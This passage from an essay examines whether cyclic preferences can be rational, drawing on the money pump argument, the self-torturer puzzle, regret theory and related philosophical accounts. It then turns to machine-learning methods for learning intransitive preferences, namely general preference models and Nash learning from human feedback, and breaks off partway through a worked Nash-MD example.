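Gustafsson does not think such points matter, because he isn't arguing that cyclic preferences are likely to cost people money. In his view, whether someone is rational should not depend on the situation they happen to be in. If a person's preferences would force them to act irrationally in some possible situation, the preferences are at fault, even if no exploiter ever appears.

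However, this makes the argument less useful as practical advice. Carlsmith imagined that Francene would give up her cyclic preferences about holidays because of the money she stood to lose. If nobody is ever going to exploit her, she has no such reason. She might still want to be rational for its own sake, or accept that preferences that could be exploited are faulty even if nobody exploits them. But a theory of what is good for Francene would also have to explain why a harmless fault in the structure of her desires should change which holiday is best for her.

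### Coherence as part of the ideal

Some philosophers treat coherence as part of being fully rational. Edward mentions in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples* that the mathematician Leonard Savage felt much the same discomfort when he found his preferences were cyclic as when he found his beliefs were contradictory. If a cycle is a kind of contradiction, a fully rational adviser would have no cyclic preferences or contradictory beliefs.

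Michael Smith's account of reasons leads towards this view. It builds on Bernard Williams's argument that a person has a reason to do something if it accords with certain idealised desires. Smith (2004) explains that idealising desires, in this sense, means making them conform to principles of reason, so the result depends heavily on what those principles are. Hills (2008) says in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* that Smith goes beyond Williams by requiring people to make their desires systematically justifiable.

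Someone who did this would look for general desires that could justify their particular preferences. The candidate in the dean's office might notice that he puts prestige first when salaries are close and money first when they are far apart. If he found no good reason for switching, he might settle on a fixed exchange rate between prestige and money, and his cycle would disappear. But he might also decide that small differences in salary don't matter to him while large ones do, and see nothing to correct.

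The comparison with contradictory beliefs is also weaker than it looks. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, but the candidate can act on each of his three preferences whenever only two jobs are available, so he does not want anything impossible.

The comparison would work better if preferring one job to another included judging that it is better for oneself. Assuming that "better for" is transitive, at least one of the candidate's three judgements would be false. But someone who holds a subjective account of well-being cannot easily use this argument. On such an account, one job is better for the candidate because his idealised self would prefer it. So we would need to know that idealised preferences are transitive before we could assume that "better for" is.

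A further objection is that Smith's approach builds the absence of cycles into the ideal. If being fully rational partly means having no cyclic preferences, then it is trivial that fully rational people have none. We would still need to know why someone with cyclic preferences should defer to this idealised version of themselves. The reason can't be that the idealised version understands the options better, at least for someone like the ice cream taster, who already has that understanding.

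Hills argues that rational deliberation does not require people to make their desires systematically justifiable. If this is right, someone could deliberate faultlessly and still have cyclic desires. Smith himself now believes that *The Moral Problem* was wrong about what makes intrinsic desires open to criticism, and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency. Defenders of coherence could use the money pump argument to explain why coherence belongs in the ideal, but they would then rely on all of its disputed premises.

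### Who has a reason to avoid cycles

Thoma asks whether a ban on cycles could follow from instrumental rationality alone, which means taking good means to whatever ends you have. Her example is a tenant choosing between three flats that cost the same:

| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 m² | A garden | 5 minutes |
| Medium | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
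| Large | 100 m² | A brick wall | 30 minutes |

The tenant prefers the medium flat to the small one, the large flat to the medium one, and the small flat to the large one. In each case the flat she prefers is better in two of the three respects. If a letting agent leads her round this cycle and charges her $25 to return to the small flat, she has lost money and gained nothing she wanted. Thoma argues that to explain why this is a mistake, we have to look beyond the tenant's preferences between whole flats to the desires behind them, for space, a good view, a short commute and money.

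But those desires do not determine exactly how the tenant should trade space against a view or a commute. If one ranking of the flats fairly summarises her desires, other rankings probably do too, and her original cycle might as well. She can therefore avoid losing money by refusing one of the swaps, even though she prefers the flat on offer. Refusing is still consistent with her desires, because another equally good summary of them ranks the flat she already has above the one on offer.

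Gustafsson would say that the tenant acts irrationally when she refuses, because her preference already takes account of everything she cares about. For Thoma, a preference between flats only summarises the tenant's desires, which may support more than one summary. This will be familiar to anyone who finds it hard to weigh up several things they care about, but it undermines the money pump only if the tenant is free to act on a summary she has not adopted.

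Economists often avoid this question by defining a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. On this definition, if the tenant refuses the large flat, she does not prefer it at that moment. But dispositions can change, so the tenant could have cyclic dispositions most of the time and be disposed to stop when another swap would cost her money.

Acyclic dispositions don't guarantee her safety either. Suppose she ranks the large flat first, the medium one second and the small one last, and swaps small for medium and then medium for large. Her ranking then changes, so that when the agent offers her the small flat for $25, she values it more than the large one, even after the fee. She pays, although her ranking was acyclic at every moment.

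A person whose preference ranking is both acyclic and stable is sure to escape the money pump. Thoma concludes that the pump justifies acyclic preferences only to people who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time. Such people have a reason not to escape the pump by changing their dispositions at the last minute. Instrumental rationality cannot require anyone to want stability, because it does not determine what people should want.

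One question is whether an idealised person would want stable preferences. Thoma sees something attractive in being settled about how to trade off one's desires, and doesn't think it unusual to want this stability. Stability is also useful in practice, because people often don't know what offers they will get and forget the ones they have had, and a stable ranking keeps them from accidentally making a loss. But as Thoma points out, this benefit disappears if someone knows all their future choices and what they will forget. In theories of idealised desires, the ideal person often has this knowledge, so the more fully we idealise someone's information, the less practical reason they have to want stability.

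Railton's theory does not avoid this problem, even though his fully informed adviser considers what the actual person, who does forget things, should want. The adviser might well want them to settle on a ranking of the flats and stick to it, because this would help them manage their affairs, as keeping a diary would. But that would not show that one ranking was truer to their desires than the others.

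In *Preferences*, Thoma (2024) discusses Chrisoula Andreou's defence of cyclic preferences and describes another way to keep a cycle without losing money. When choosing among several options, the person follows a rule that excludes an option if they prefer some other available option both to it and to everything it beats. In the money pump, the rule excludes A− because the person prefers A both to A− and to B, the only option that A− beats. The rule allows A, B and C.

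Thoma suggests applying this rule to a whole series of choices, so that a person must not knowingly end up with an excluded option. They would then have to refuse at least one trade that they would prefer to accept. She does not think this is especially strange, since anyone with cyclic preferences who has to choose from A, B and C all at once must also take one option while preferring another.

Gustafsson's argument rules this out because he assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. At the third offer, the person can have either C or A, and on his view the earlier offers no longer matter. Whether the money pump succeeds against Thoma's rule depends largely on this assumption, and people who already think cyclic preferences can be reasonable have little reason to accept it.

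### Which preference should go

Even if all these objections fail, the money pump shows only that the person should break the cycle, not which preference to give up, as in Francene's case. An exploiter could start the person with A, B or C, and giving up any one of the three preferences would stop the pump. The dean's candidate could decide that salary matters less than he thought, or that prestige does, and either change would protect him equally well from the pump.

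Coherence does not settle whether fully rational desires can contain cycles either. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, found Smith's case for convergence among ideal reasoners inadequate long before Smith did, and a similar doubt applies to one person's desires. When Thoma tries to rank the three flats, she can be confident that the tenant should not prefer the small flat with a $25 fee to the same flat without one. But ranking the flats by size, view and commute gives three different orders, and a majority vote among them produces the cycle again. Weighing the features by how strongly the tenant desires them might help, but Thoma doubts that it would always leave a single ranking.

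The person may not even need a full ranking. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has no view about how A compares with C, has neither a cycle nor a full ranking. Gustafsson also argues against such gaps, but he needs further premises. Preferences with a gap may permit a series of trades that loses money, but they do not force the person to make it.

If the person choosing between jobs gives up the preference for C over A because it is the weakest of the three, they are applying a further rule, that weak preferences should give way to strong ones. Neither the money pump argument nor the demand for coherence supports that rule.

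## The view that some cycles survive full reflection

Coherence does not determine which preference a person should give up to break a cycle, and some philosophers argue that the person need not give up any. On this view, a person can know all the relevant facts, think carefully and still have cyclic preferences about their own life without making a mistake.

### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) gives the best-known example. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through their body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week the person may turn the dial up by one setting in return for $10,000, but they can never turn it down. The steps are so small that the person cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the pain at setting 1,000 is excruciating.

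For any two neighbouring settings, the person prefers the higher one, because it seems to feel no worse and pays $10,000 more. But by setting 1,000, as White (2017) explains, they would return all $10 million to have the device turned off. Their preferences are:

1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1, 3 ≻ 2, …, 1000 ≻ 999, but 0 ≻ 1000

This is a preference cycle with 1,001 options, and ignorance does not seem to explain it. Before the first week, the person can try every setting for as long as they like. They know what each setting pays, that the current does them no harm apart from the pain, and that they can never turn the dial back. They can also see where they will end up if they turn it up every week. Nobody is tricking them, and they have enough willpower to stop.

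Quinn thought these preferences were entirely natural. He advised the person to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though they will prefer the next setting when they get there.

### Whether some step has to matter

The main reply is that the description of the case contradicts itself. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, imagine that the person turns the dial up from 0 and writes down how each setting feels. At setting 0 they write "no discomfort". If each setting felt the same as the one before, they would write "no discomfort" all the way up to setting 1,000, where they are in agony. So at least one step must change how they feel.

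This does not require unusually sharp senses. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts does not register most small increases in voltage, but it must switch from 0 to 1 at some point as the voltage rises. A person's feelings are less regular than a meter's readings, so Voorhoeve and Binmore describe each setting by how likely the person is to feel a given level of discomfort at any moment. The chances might be 82% for no discomfort and 18% for slight discomfort at setting 10, and 81% and 19% at setting 11. Someone who switched back and forth between the two settings might well notice no difference.

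The person at setting 10 then has to decide whether $10,000 is worth one more percentage point of slight discomfort. Most people would say yes. Quinn's puzzle therefore returns in a form proposed by Erik Carlson, in which some steps do make a difference but each difference is small enough to accept for $10,000.

To rule out this version, the critic has to show that at least one step makes the person worse off. Suppose u(n) is how good it is for the person to stop at setting n. The change from u(0) to u(1000) is the sum of the changes at the 1,000 steps. Since the person prefers 0 to 1,000, that sum is negative, so at least one step must make things worse. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the person has a utility function, and nobody with cyclic preferences has one. A defender of the cycle can reply that each setting has a value only in comparison with another, and that the comparisons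 at each step need not sum to the comparison between 0 and 1,000.

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, gives a more intuitive reason to expect a bad step. The first $10,000 may change the person's life, but the 900th will hardly affect it. If each extra unit of pain is about as bad as the last, the money must at some point stop being worth the extra pain, and the best setting is the one just before that. Economists reason the same way about pollution, where the best level is the point beyond which a little more would do society more harm than good.

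Budolfson also describes a case that favours Quinn's side. Suppose the person starts at the best setting and has a single chance to be paid $10,000 to go one setting higher, knowing that this would leave them slightly worse off overall. Accepting might still seem reasonable, because the extra pain seems trivial and $10,000 does not. But if the person really would be worse off even with the money, the extra pain matters more to them than $10,000 does, and it is hard to see how it could be trivial.

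Other philosophers doubt that there must be an exact best setting. *Rational Powers in Action III*, a blog post about a book on practical reason, compares the self-torturer with someone who listens to the radio while baking. It argues against the idea that there must be a last moment when this person can stop listening without spoiling the baking and that they act rationally only if they stop then.

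Voorhoeve and Binmore have their own explanation of why people would keep turning the dial. When two options are similar in one respect, people often ignore that respect and decide by the others, as Tversky's employer did with candidates whose IQ scores were close. This saves effort, but someone who ignores a small increase in pain 1,000 times ends up in agony. Voorhoeve and Binmore think rational people would revise their preferences once they saw this. Their explanation fits a person who overlooks the extra pain, but not someone who pays attention to it at every step and still thinks the $10,000 is worth it.

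The person in Quinn's example may also know less than it seems. Budolfson points out that trying a setting beforehand does not tell someone what it is like to live with the pain, or what a fortune is worth to someone always in pain. Full-information accounts of well-being require that knowledge. Someone who could vividly imagine all 1,001 lives might find that the best ones lie in a certain range and that the later steps are bad bargains. The example therefore shows that a well-informed person could have cyclic preferences, but it is weaker evidence that a fully informed person could.

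### Regret about the option refused

Cycles with only three options are harder to explain by tiny differences. Regret is one possible cause. In regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, how a person values a result depends partly on what they would have got from the option they turned down.

Suppose someone draws a ball from a bag that contains one red, one green and one blue ball. They can bet on the draw in three ways:

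| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| B | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| C | $20 | $30 | $10 |

Each gamble gives an equal chance of $10, $20 and $30, so a person who cared only about the money would be indifferent between them. But suppose the person choosing will see the ball and feel regret in proportion to the square of the amount they missed. Missing $20 then hurts four times as much as missing $10.

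If they choose A over B, they miss out on $10 when the ball is green and $10 when it is blue, which gives 100 + 100 = 200 units of regret. If they choose B over A, they miss out on $20 when the ball is red, which gives 400 units. So they prefer A to B. They also prefer B to C and C to A, by the same calculation with the colours changed.

This person knows all the prizes and chances, and predicts their own feelings correctly. Loomes and Sugden thought it could be rational to take such feelings into account. One might object that an ideally rational person would not regret the result of a fair draw, since they could not have known which ball would come up. But on Railton's account, the ideal adviser has to say what the actual person should want, and the actual person will feel the regret.

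Despite the cycle, this person may still be able to choose when all three gambles are on offer. If they then compare each result with the best they could have got with that colour, every gamble leaves them $20 short with one colour, $10 short with another and nothing short with the third. They have no reason to prefer one gamble to the others, although they strictly prefer one gamble in every pair.

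### Fred's lunch

In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) defends a cycle that involves neither chance nor regret. Fred can buy a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He likes saltimbocca best, then spaghetti, then pizza. An extra $2 hardly matters to him, but an extra $4 does. At these prices, he therefore prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti, but pizza to saltimbocca.

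Baumann gives numbers for how much each difference in taste and price matters to Fred:

| Choice | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

The totals form a strength-of-preference function, and all three are positive. In the taste column, two differences of 0.3 add up to one of 0.6. The price column isn't additive, because two differences of $2 together count for 0.002, while one difference of $4 counts for 0.799. Baumann calls a criterion like price non-linear.

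Baumann contrasts Fred with Kurt, who prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana, although only taste matters to him. Baumann finds Kurt's cycle unintelligible and thinks it is probably irrational. He thinks a rational person's preferences can be cyclic only if they depend on at least two criteria and at least one of these is non-linear. He thinks most important decisions meet these conditions.

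An obvious objection is that Fred should decide how good each lunch is on its own and then rank them. Baumann replies that a desire has no strength on its own, because to want something strongly is to prefer it to other things. He also denies that Fred could avoid the cycle by considering all three lunches together, since any such judgement would have to rest on pairwise comparisons. This seems too strong. People often choose from a menu without comparing every pair of dishes, and it is not obvious that their pairwise preferences are more basic than their choice from the whole menu.

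Fred might also change his attitude to money if he thought about it. He knows that two steps of $2 make $4, so he could ask why $4 matters so much to him when he dismisses each $2. Baumann says that Fred notices all the relevant differences and that nothing more rational is open to him. But Fred could start to care a little about each $2, as a person on a budget does. Baumann's numbers show that a cycle can arise from attitudes that are easy to understand, but not whether those attitudes would survive reflection.

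If Fred's preferences are still cyclic after full reflection, Baumann thinks rationality does not settle which lunch he should have, and that he should just pick one, since going without lunch would be worse.

### Describing the options more finely

Someone who wants to keep transitivity can say that these examples describe the options too roughly. Pizza when spaghetti was available is one option, and pizza when saltimbocca was available is another. Fred prefers

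- spaghetti when pizza was available to pizza when spaghetti was available;
- saltimbocca when spaghetti was available to spaghetti when saltimbocca was available;
- pizza when saltimbocca was available to saltimbocca when pizza was available.

There are now six options instead of three. None of them appears in more than one comparison, so there is no cycle.

But this method works for any choices at all. Assigning 1 to the chosen option in each pair and 0 to the refused option produces a utility function that fits. Even Kurt's preferences become transitive, so transitivity no longer rules out any set of choices. Baumann points out that transitivity also stops being useful for people with ordinary rankings. If someone prefers saltimbocca to spaghetti and spaghetti to pizza, we can no longer infer that they prefer saltimbocca to pizza, because the descriptions in the three comparisons do not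 match.

Baumann considers another version, in which people compare differences. For example, Fred would rather have spaghetti instead of pizza than spend $2 instead of $4. This also removes his cycle, but it has the same drawback.

A defender of transitivity therefore needs to limit when two descriptions pick out different options. Gustafsson counts outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Winning $10 after missing $30 feels worse than winning $10 after missing $20, so it is reasonable to count these as different outcomes. The person with the three gambles then has no cycle among fully described outcomes. Fred's pizza, however, tastes and costs the same whichever other dish he could have had. Unless he feels something like regret about the other dish, the finer description seems to serve only to remove the cycle.

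*Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* (Dohrn 2024) examines a proposal by José Luis Bermúdez that takes fine description further. Bermúdez holds that people have preferences about outcomes under a description, even when they know that two descriptions fit the same outcome. Someone might prefer a night at home to a party when they think of the night at home as a rest, but prefer the party when they think of staying home as missing out. Dohrn doubts that both of these are preferences. If the person thinks it over and freely goes to the party, it is simpler to say that they preferred the party and also wished to rest.

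### Disorderly preferences and self-restraint

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou holds that difficult choices can give rational people disorderly preferences, including cyclic ones like the self-torturer's, and that rationality should help them cope. In *Choosing Well*, Andreou (2023) compares the self-torturer's case with eating too much or saving too little, where each snack or purchase seems trivial but the total does not. In a note to an earlier paper, she allows that a person may be stuck with cyclic preferences even after becoming fully informed. She thinks such a person should not always act on them.

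Andreou's solution relies on the fact that people sort options into categories such as terrible, good and fantastic, as well as comparing them. According to Budolfson's account of her view, a person must not end up with an option from a lower category than they could have had. The self-torturer should therefore stop at one of the fantastic settings. They will still prefer the next setting, but that is unavoidable because they prefer some other setting to each one. Andreou applies this rule to the whole series of choices, because no single turn of the dial would break it.

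This works only if the categories have vague boundaries. If there were a last fantastic setting, the person would presumably prefer it to the next one, and there would be no cycle. Baumann faces the same problem. He holds that a good option is always better than a bad one and concludes that no rational cycle can contain both. With sharp boundaries, that would rule out the self-torturer's cycle, which runs from very good settings to terrible ones. Andreou can say that no single step leads from a clearly fantastic setting to one that clearly isn't.

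Thoma doubts that the categories are necessary. She applies the choice rule described earlier, which excludes an option if the person prefers some other option both to it and to everything it beats. The person prefers a setting with little pain and a fair amount of money to one with terrible pain, and to everything the painful setting beats, so the rule excludes the painful setting. Thoma also argues that categories, like preferences between whole options, summarise what people care about, and that people can get either wrong. If someone calls one option fantastic and another merely acceptable but prefers the acceptable one, at least one of these judgements is probably a mistake.

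Both rules are hard for the self-torturer to follow in practice. Budolfson notes that the self-torturer will not know at the start where the fantastic settings are, and may have passed most of them before learning enough to tell. An AI system that advises an actual person cannot assume that the person has this knowledge, although a theory of idealised desires can.

### Cycles as indecision

Many choices come up only once, so they involve no series of trades or steps. Sandmann (2023), in *Irrationality and Indecision*, describes Sophie, a student who has to choose her main subject. She prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She could ignore one subject and choose between the other two, but then she would leave out something she considers relevant. She wants to justify her choice to herself, but whichever subject she considers, she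 prefers another. Sandmann says that if she cannot resolve this, she is undecided.

On this reading, Sophie has a view about each pair of subjects but no settled preference about which of the three to study. This is different from being unsure which subject is best for her, because Sandmann does not assume there is a right answer for her to discover.

Sophie may find a way to choose. She might think of mathematics and prefer it to all three. She might learn that philosophy students can take classes on the foundations of quantum theory, which is what attracted her to physics, and come to prefer philosophy to both of the others. She might also lower her standards and pick a subject at random. In each case, Sandmann calls her provisionally undecided. But if she has thought of everything she can and still refuses to make an arbitrary choice, she is solidly undecided.

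How Sophie gets out of a cycle matters for a theory of idealised desires. A fully informed Sophie would already know about mathematics and the quantum theory classes, so idealisation would remove those cycles by supplying facts. Picking at random gives her a subject to study but no reason to prefer it. If she simply starts to think of philosophy in a more flattering way, it is unclear whether she has discovered what she wants or talked herself into wanting it. This does not trouble Sandmann, because he is describing Sophie's state of mind from her own point of view. A theory of what is good for Sophie would need a criterion for which ways of rethinking the options count as improvements.

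Sandmann does not claim that cycles are always rational. The preferences that leave someone undecided can also lead them to lose money in a series of trades.

### What a learner should aim at

These accounts differ on what an AI system should do when it tries to learn what someone would want on reflection. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who usually chooses job A over B, B over C and C over A, still has these preferences after reflection.

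If Baumann is right, the system should learn the cycle. It should recommend A when only A and B are available, and C when only A and C are. When all three jobs are available, it has no reason to favour any of them. Learning such preferences takes more data than learning a ranking, because the system cannot safely infer one comparison from the others. The self-torturer's 1,001 settings, for example, form 500,500 pairs.

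If the cycle comes from regret, the system can still learn a ranking, but only if it ranks each result together with the alternatives the person gave up. It would have to record what else was on offer and whether the person will find out what they missed. Its advice could change if the person would never find out.

On Andreou's view, the system should look for a set of acceptable options. To find the person's categories, it would have to ask how good each job would be, because it cannot learn this from comparisons alone. The answers may not narrow the choice among the three jobs. If the categories have sharp boundaries and the person never prefers a job in a lower category to one in a higher category, A is in at least as high a category as B, B as C, and C as A, so all three are in the same category. The categories are more useful in a long series of small choices. An assistant that granted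 the self-torturer's request every week would take them to setting 1,000. One that followed Andreou would help them stop much earlier, even though they would prefer to go one setting higher.

If the person is undecided, there is no favourite to learn yet, and the system should not report one. It could look for a fourth job or for facts that might change how the person sees the first three. But job offers expire, and if the person is still undecided at the deadline, someone has to pick. The system could pick for them if they wanted it to, but it would be wrong to describe its choice as what they wanted all along.

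The system cannot determine from choice probabilities alone which of these accounts is correct. The same figures of 90%, 70% and 60% could come from someone who is content with all three preferences, someone who expects to feel regret, or someone who is undecided and answers only because the system asked. To distinguish these cases, the system would have to ask the person why they made their choices and whether they consider the matter settled.

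## The view that learning can do without a ranking

If Baumann is right about Fred, a system that serves people like him has to learn their preferences pair by pair. Machine-learning researchers have built systems that learn this way, but usually because they train language models on comparisons from many people, and combining those comparisons can produce cycles.

Their methods change both steps of the usual training. They replace the reward model with a general preference model, which predicts the outcome of a comparison from both answers together and doesn't score either one separately. Since there are no scores to maximise, they then look for a Nash policy, which no other way of answering beats more than half the time.

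### Scores for pairs of answers

The most direct general preference model is a language model that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts which answer people would prefer. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) used one to compare summaries. Their prompt described the model as an expert rater, gave it a text with two summaries, and asked it to output 1 or 2. The prediction for one pair does not constrain the predictions for others, so such a model can represent a cycle.

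In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) see two drawbacks in having a model read both answers together. The prediction can depend on which answer comes first in the prompt. The method is also slow, because comparing 100 answers means reading 4,950 pairs separately. Their alternative reads each answer once and turns it into a vector (a list of numbers). Comparing two answers then takes only a little arithmetic on their vectors.

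In the simplest case each vector has two coordinates. If x has the vector (x₁, x₂) and y has the vector (y₁, y₂), the strength of preference for x over y is:

v(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

The function v measures how strongly x is preferred to y. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping x and y changes only its sign. Zhang and colleagues treat v as the log-odds of people choosing x over y.

It helps to draw the vectors as arrows from a common starting point. Then v(x, y) equals the length of x times the length of y times the sine of the angle from x anticlockwise to y. People prefer x to y whenever y lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from x. Take three arrows of length 1, spaced equally around a circle:

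| Answer | Direction | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

For A and B, the formula gives 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. It also gives 0.87 for B over C and for C over A, because each arrow is 120° anticlockwise from the one before. With log-odds of 0.87, people choose A over B about 70% of the time, and the same goes for B over C and C over A.

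The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the first coordinate of every vector is the answer's score and the second is always 1. The formula then reduces to r(x) − r(y). All the arrows end on the same horizontal line above the starting point, so they fit within half a turn and the preferences cannot form a cycle.

Two coordinates are also enough for the three jobs. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 2.20) for B and (−0.39, −0.41) for C give log-odds of 2.20, 0.86 and 0.41, almost exactly those in the example. Larger sets of options may need more coordinates, but Zhang and colleagues prove that k options never need more than 2k.

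Their working model uses between two and eight coordinates, arranged in pairs. It fixes the length of every vector at 1 and lets the prompt determine the weight of each pair. They expect different pairs to capture different qualities, such as correctness and style. Fixing the lengths makes the model somewhat less flexible. One pair can no longer reproduce the preferences among the three jobs, because the preference for A over B is stronger than the other two put together, but two pairs can.

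To test the model, Zhang and colleagues made cyclic data from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates four answers to each prompt for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and how well they follow instructions. They made four sets of cycles by letting a different quality decide each comparison in a cycle. The general preference model predicted 100% of comparisons correctly in every set, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

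Zhang and colleagues compare the reward model to random guessing, which is a little harsh because a ranking of three answers can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. No reward model could get more than 67% here, and three of the four results are close to that. The test shows that a general preference model can learn cycles when someone has deliberately filled the data with them, but it doesn't show how often cycles occur in ordinary feedback.

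### A ranking plus a cycle

Even if people's preferences among good answers are cyclic, they presumably prefer every good answer to a useless one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that two coordinates cannot represent both kinds of preference at once. Suppose three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. With two coordinates, each answer is an arrow in a plane, and the fourth beats only those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The arrows of a cycle go all the way round, so they cannot all lie within that half-turn. Four coordinates are enough, because one pair can represent the cycle and the other the fourth answer's advantage.

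Huang and colleagues also argue that, however many coordinates a model has, some cycle will have no answer that beats all its members. Their proof is less convincing because it uses a cycle that fills every pair of coordinates in the same way, when that cycle would also fit into a single pair and leave the others free.

Their own model gives every answer a score as well as a vector:

v(x, y) = [r(x) − r(y)] + c(x, y)

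The part in square brackets is an ordinary ranking. The part c(x, y) comes from the vectors and can contain cycles. Every strength-of-preference function splits in this way, and there is only one way to do it if c has to average zero for each option across all the options. The score r(x) is then the average strength of preference for x over every option, counting x itself as zero. For the three jobs, A scores 0.60, C scores −0.15 and B scores −0.45, which gives the following split:

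| Choice | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |

The ranking part puts A first, C second and B last, even though the person usually chooses B over C. The ranking depends on scores averaged over the jobs on offer, so adding a fourth job could change the order of the first three. Showing that the person should adopt this ranking would take a further argument.

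The trained model separates the two parts less cleanly. For c to average zero, the vectors of all the answers should average (0, 0), but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues accept that the cyclic part may therefore include some of the ranking.

They tested the model on artificial data, again made from UltraFeedback. For each prompt they picked three answers that formed a cycle, each beating the next on a different quality, and a fourth that beat the other three on all of these qualities. This gives six comparisons, three within the cycle and three with the fourth answer.

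The models learned in two stages, with accuracy rising from about 50% to about 75% and then approaching 100%. We would expect 75% from a model that has learned that the fourth answer always wins, which settles three comparisons, but is still guessing at the other three. Models with both a score and vectors finished the first stage sooner than a four-coordinate model without a score, and ended up more accurate. A two-coordinate model without a score never learned the cyclic part. It could have represented the cycle alone, but not together with an answer that beats everything in it.

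On ordinary benchmarks the differences are smaller. Zhang and colleagues reported that switching from a reward model to a general preference model raised average accuracy on a test called RewardBench from 74.9% to 82.3% for a small language model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% for a larger one. When Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of model again and used a newer version of the test, most of this advantage disappeared:

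| Model | Small language model | Larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model, 2 coordinates | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General preference model, 4 coordinates | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Score plus 2 coordinates | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The model with both a score and vectors does best, but only by about a point. It is hard to know whether cycles contribute to this gain, since a more flexible model might do slightly better for other reasons.

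### The preference game

A general preference model predicts which response wins each comparison, but a language model still has to produce one response. If preferences among the possible responses form a cycle, none of them is best.

Munos and colleagues approach this as a game. Two players each choose a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Each policy produces an answer, and a person chooses between them. The first player's payoff is the probability that the person prefers the first answer:

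P(π over π′) = the average of P(y over y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

The second player gets 1 minus this amount. The aim is to find the policy whose win rate against its most dangerous opponent is as high as possible:

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π over π′)]

In the equal cycle, each of the three answers beats the next 70% of the time. A policy that always gives A wins only 30% of the time against one that always gives C, and policies that always give B or always give C have the same weakness against another answer. A Nash policy here gives each answer a third of the time. Against an opponent who always gives A, it wins 50% of the time when it gives A, 30% when it gives B and 70% when it gives C, which averages 50%. It also wins 50% of the time against B and against C, and therefore against any mixture of the three.

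A Nash policy exists for any preferences over a finite set of answers:

1. Let V be the highest win rate a player can guarantee, whatever the other player does.
2. The second player can guarantee V too, because the game is the same from both sides. The two win rates add up to 1, so the second player can hold the first to 1 − V.
3. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in a game like this, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them, provided both can choose at random. So V = 1 − V, and V is one half.

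If a policy guarantees a win rate of at least one half, no other policy beats it more than half the time. The proof depends on random choice, which a language model already uses when it samples words from a probability distribution.

If people prefer one answer to all the others, the Nash policy is to give that answer every time, which is also the answer a ranking would put first. There can be several Nash policies. If two equally good answers beat everything else, any mixture of the two is a Nash policy.

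The payoff can be the log-odds instead of the win rate, as in Zhang and colleagues' own training method. The log-odds can grow without limit, while a win rate cannot rise above 100%, so using the log-odds gives more weight to nearly unanimous preferences. Both payoffs give the same Nash policy in an equal cycle, but they give different mixtures in an uneven one, such as the cycle among the three jobs.

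### Nash learning from human feedback

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, credit Munos and his co-authors with the first formal treatment of cyclic preferences in learning from human feedback. That work, which appeared online in 2023, includes both the game and Nash-MD, a method for finding the Nash policy.

The version of the game that Munos and colleagues solve has an extra term. They start from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training, and penalise each player for moving away from it:

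P_τ(π over π′) = P(π over π′) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π′, μ)

Here μ is the reference model and τ sets the size of the penalty. KL(π, μ) is the average of ln[π(y)/μ(y)] over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows when π often gives answers that μ would rarely give.

They have two reasons for the penalty. The preference model has mostly seen answers like those of the reference model, so its predictions about very different answers may be wrong. Developers may also want to stay near a policy they know to be safe. The penalty also helps mathematically, because it gives the game exactly one equilibrium. But this equilibrium is generally not a Nash policy of the original game, so without the penalty another policy might beat it more than half the time.

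Nash-MD repeats three steps. The learning rate η controls how far the policy moves each time.

1. Mix the current policy with the reference model. For each answer, raise the current probability to the power 1 − ητ, multiply it by the reference probability to the power ητ, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Work out how often each answer would win against answers drawn from this mixture.
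3. Multiply each answer's probability in the mixture by e^(η × its win rate) and rescale again. The result is the new policy.

In one example round for the equal cycle, the current policy gives A 80% of the time, the reference model gives each answer a third of the time, η is 1 and τ is 0.1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Mixture | 76.5% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
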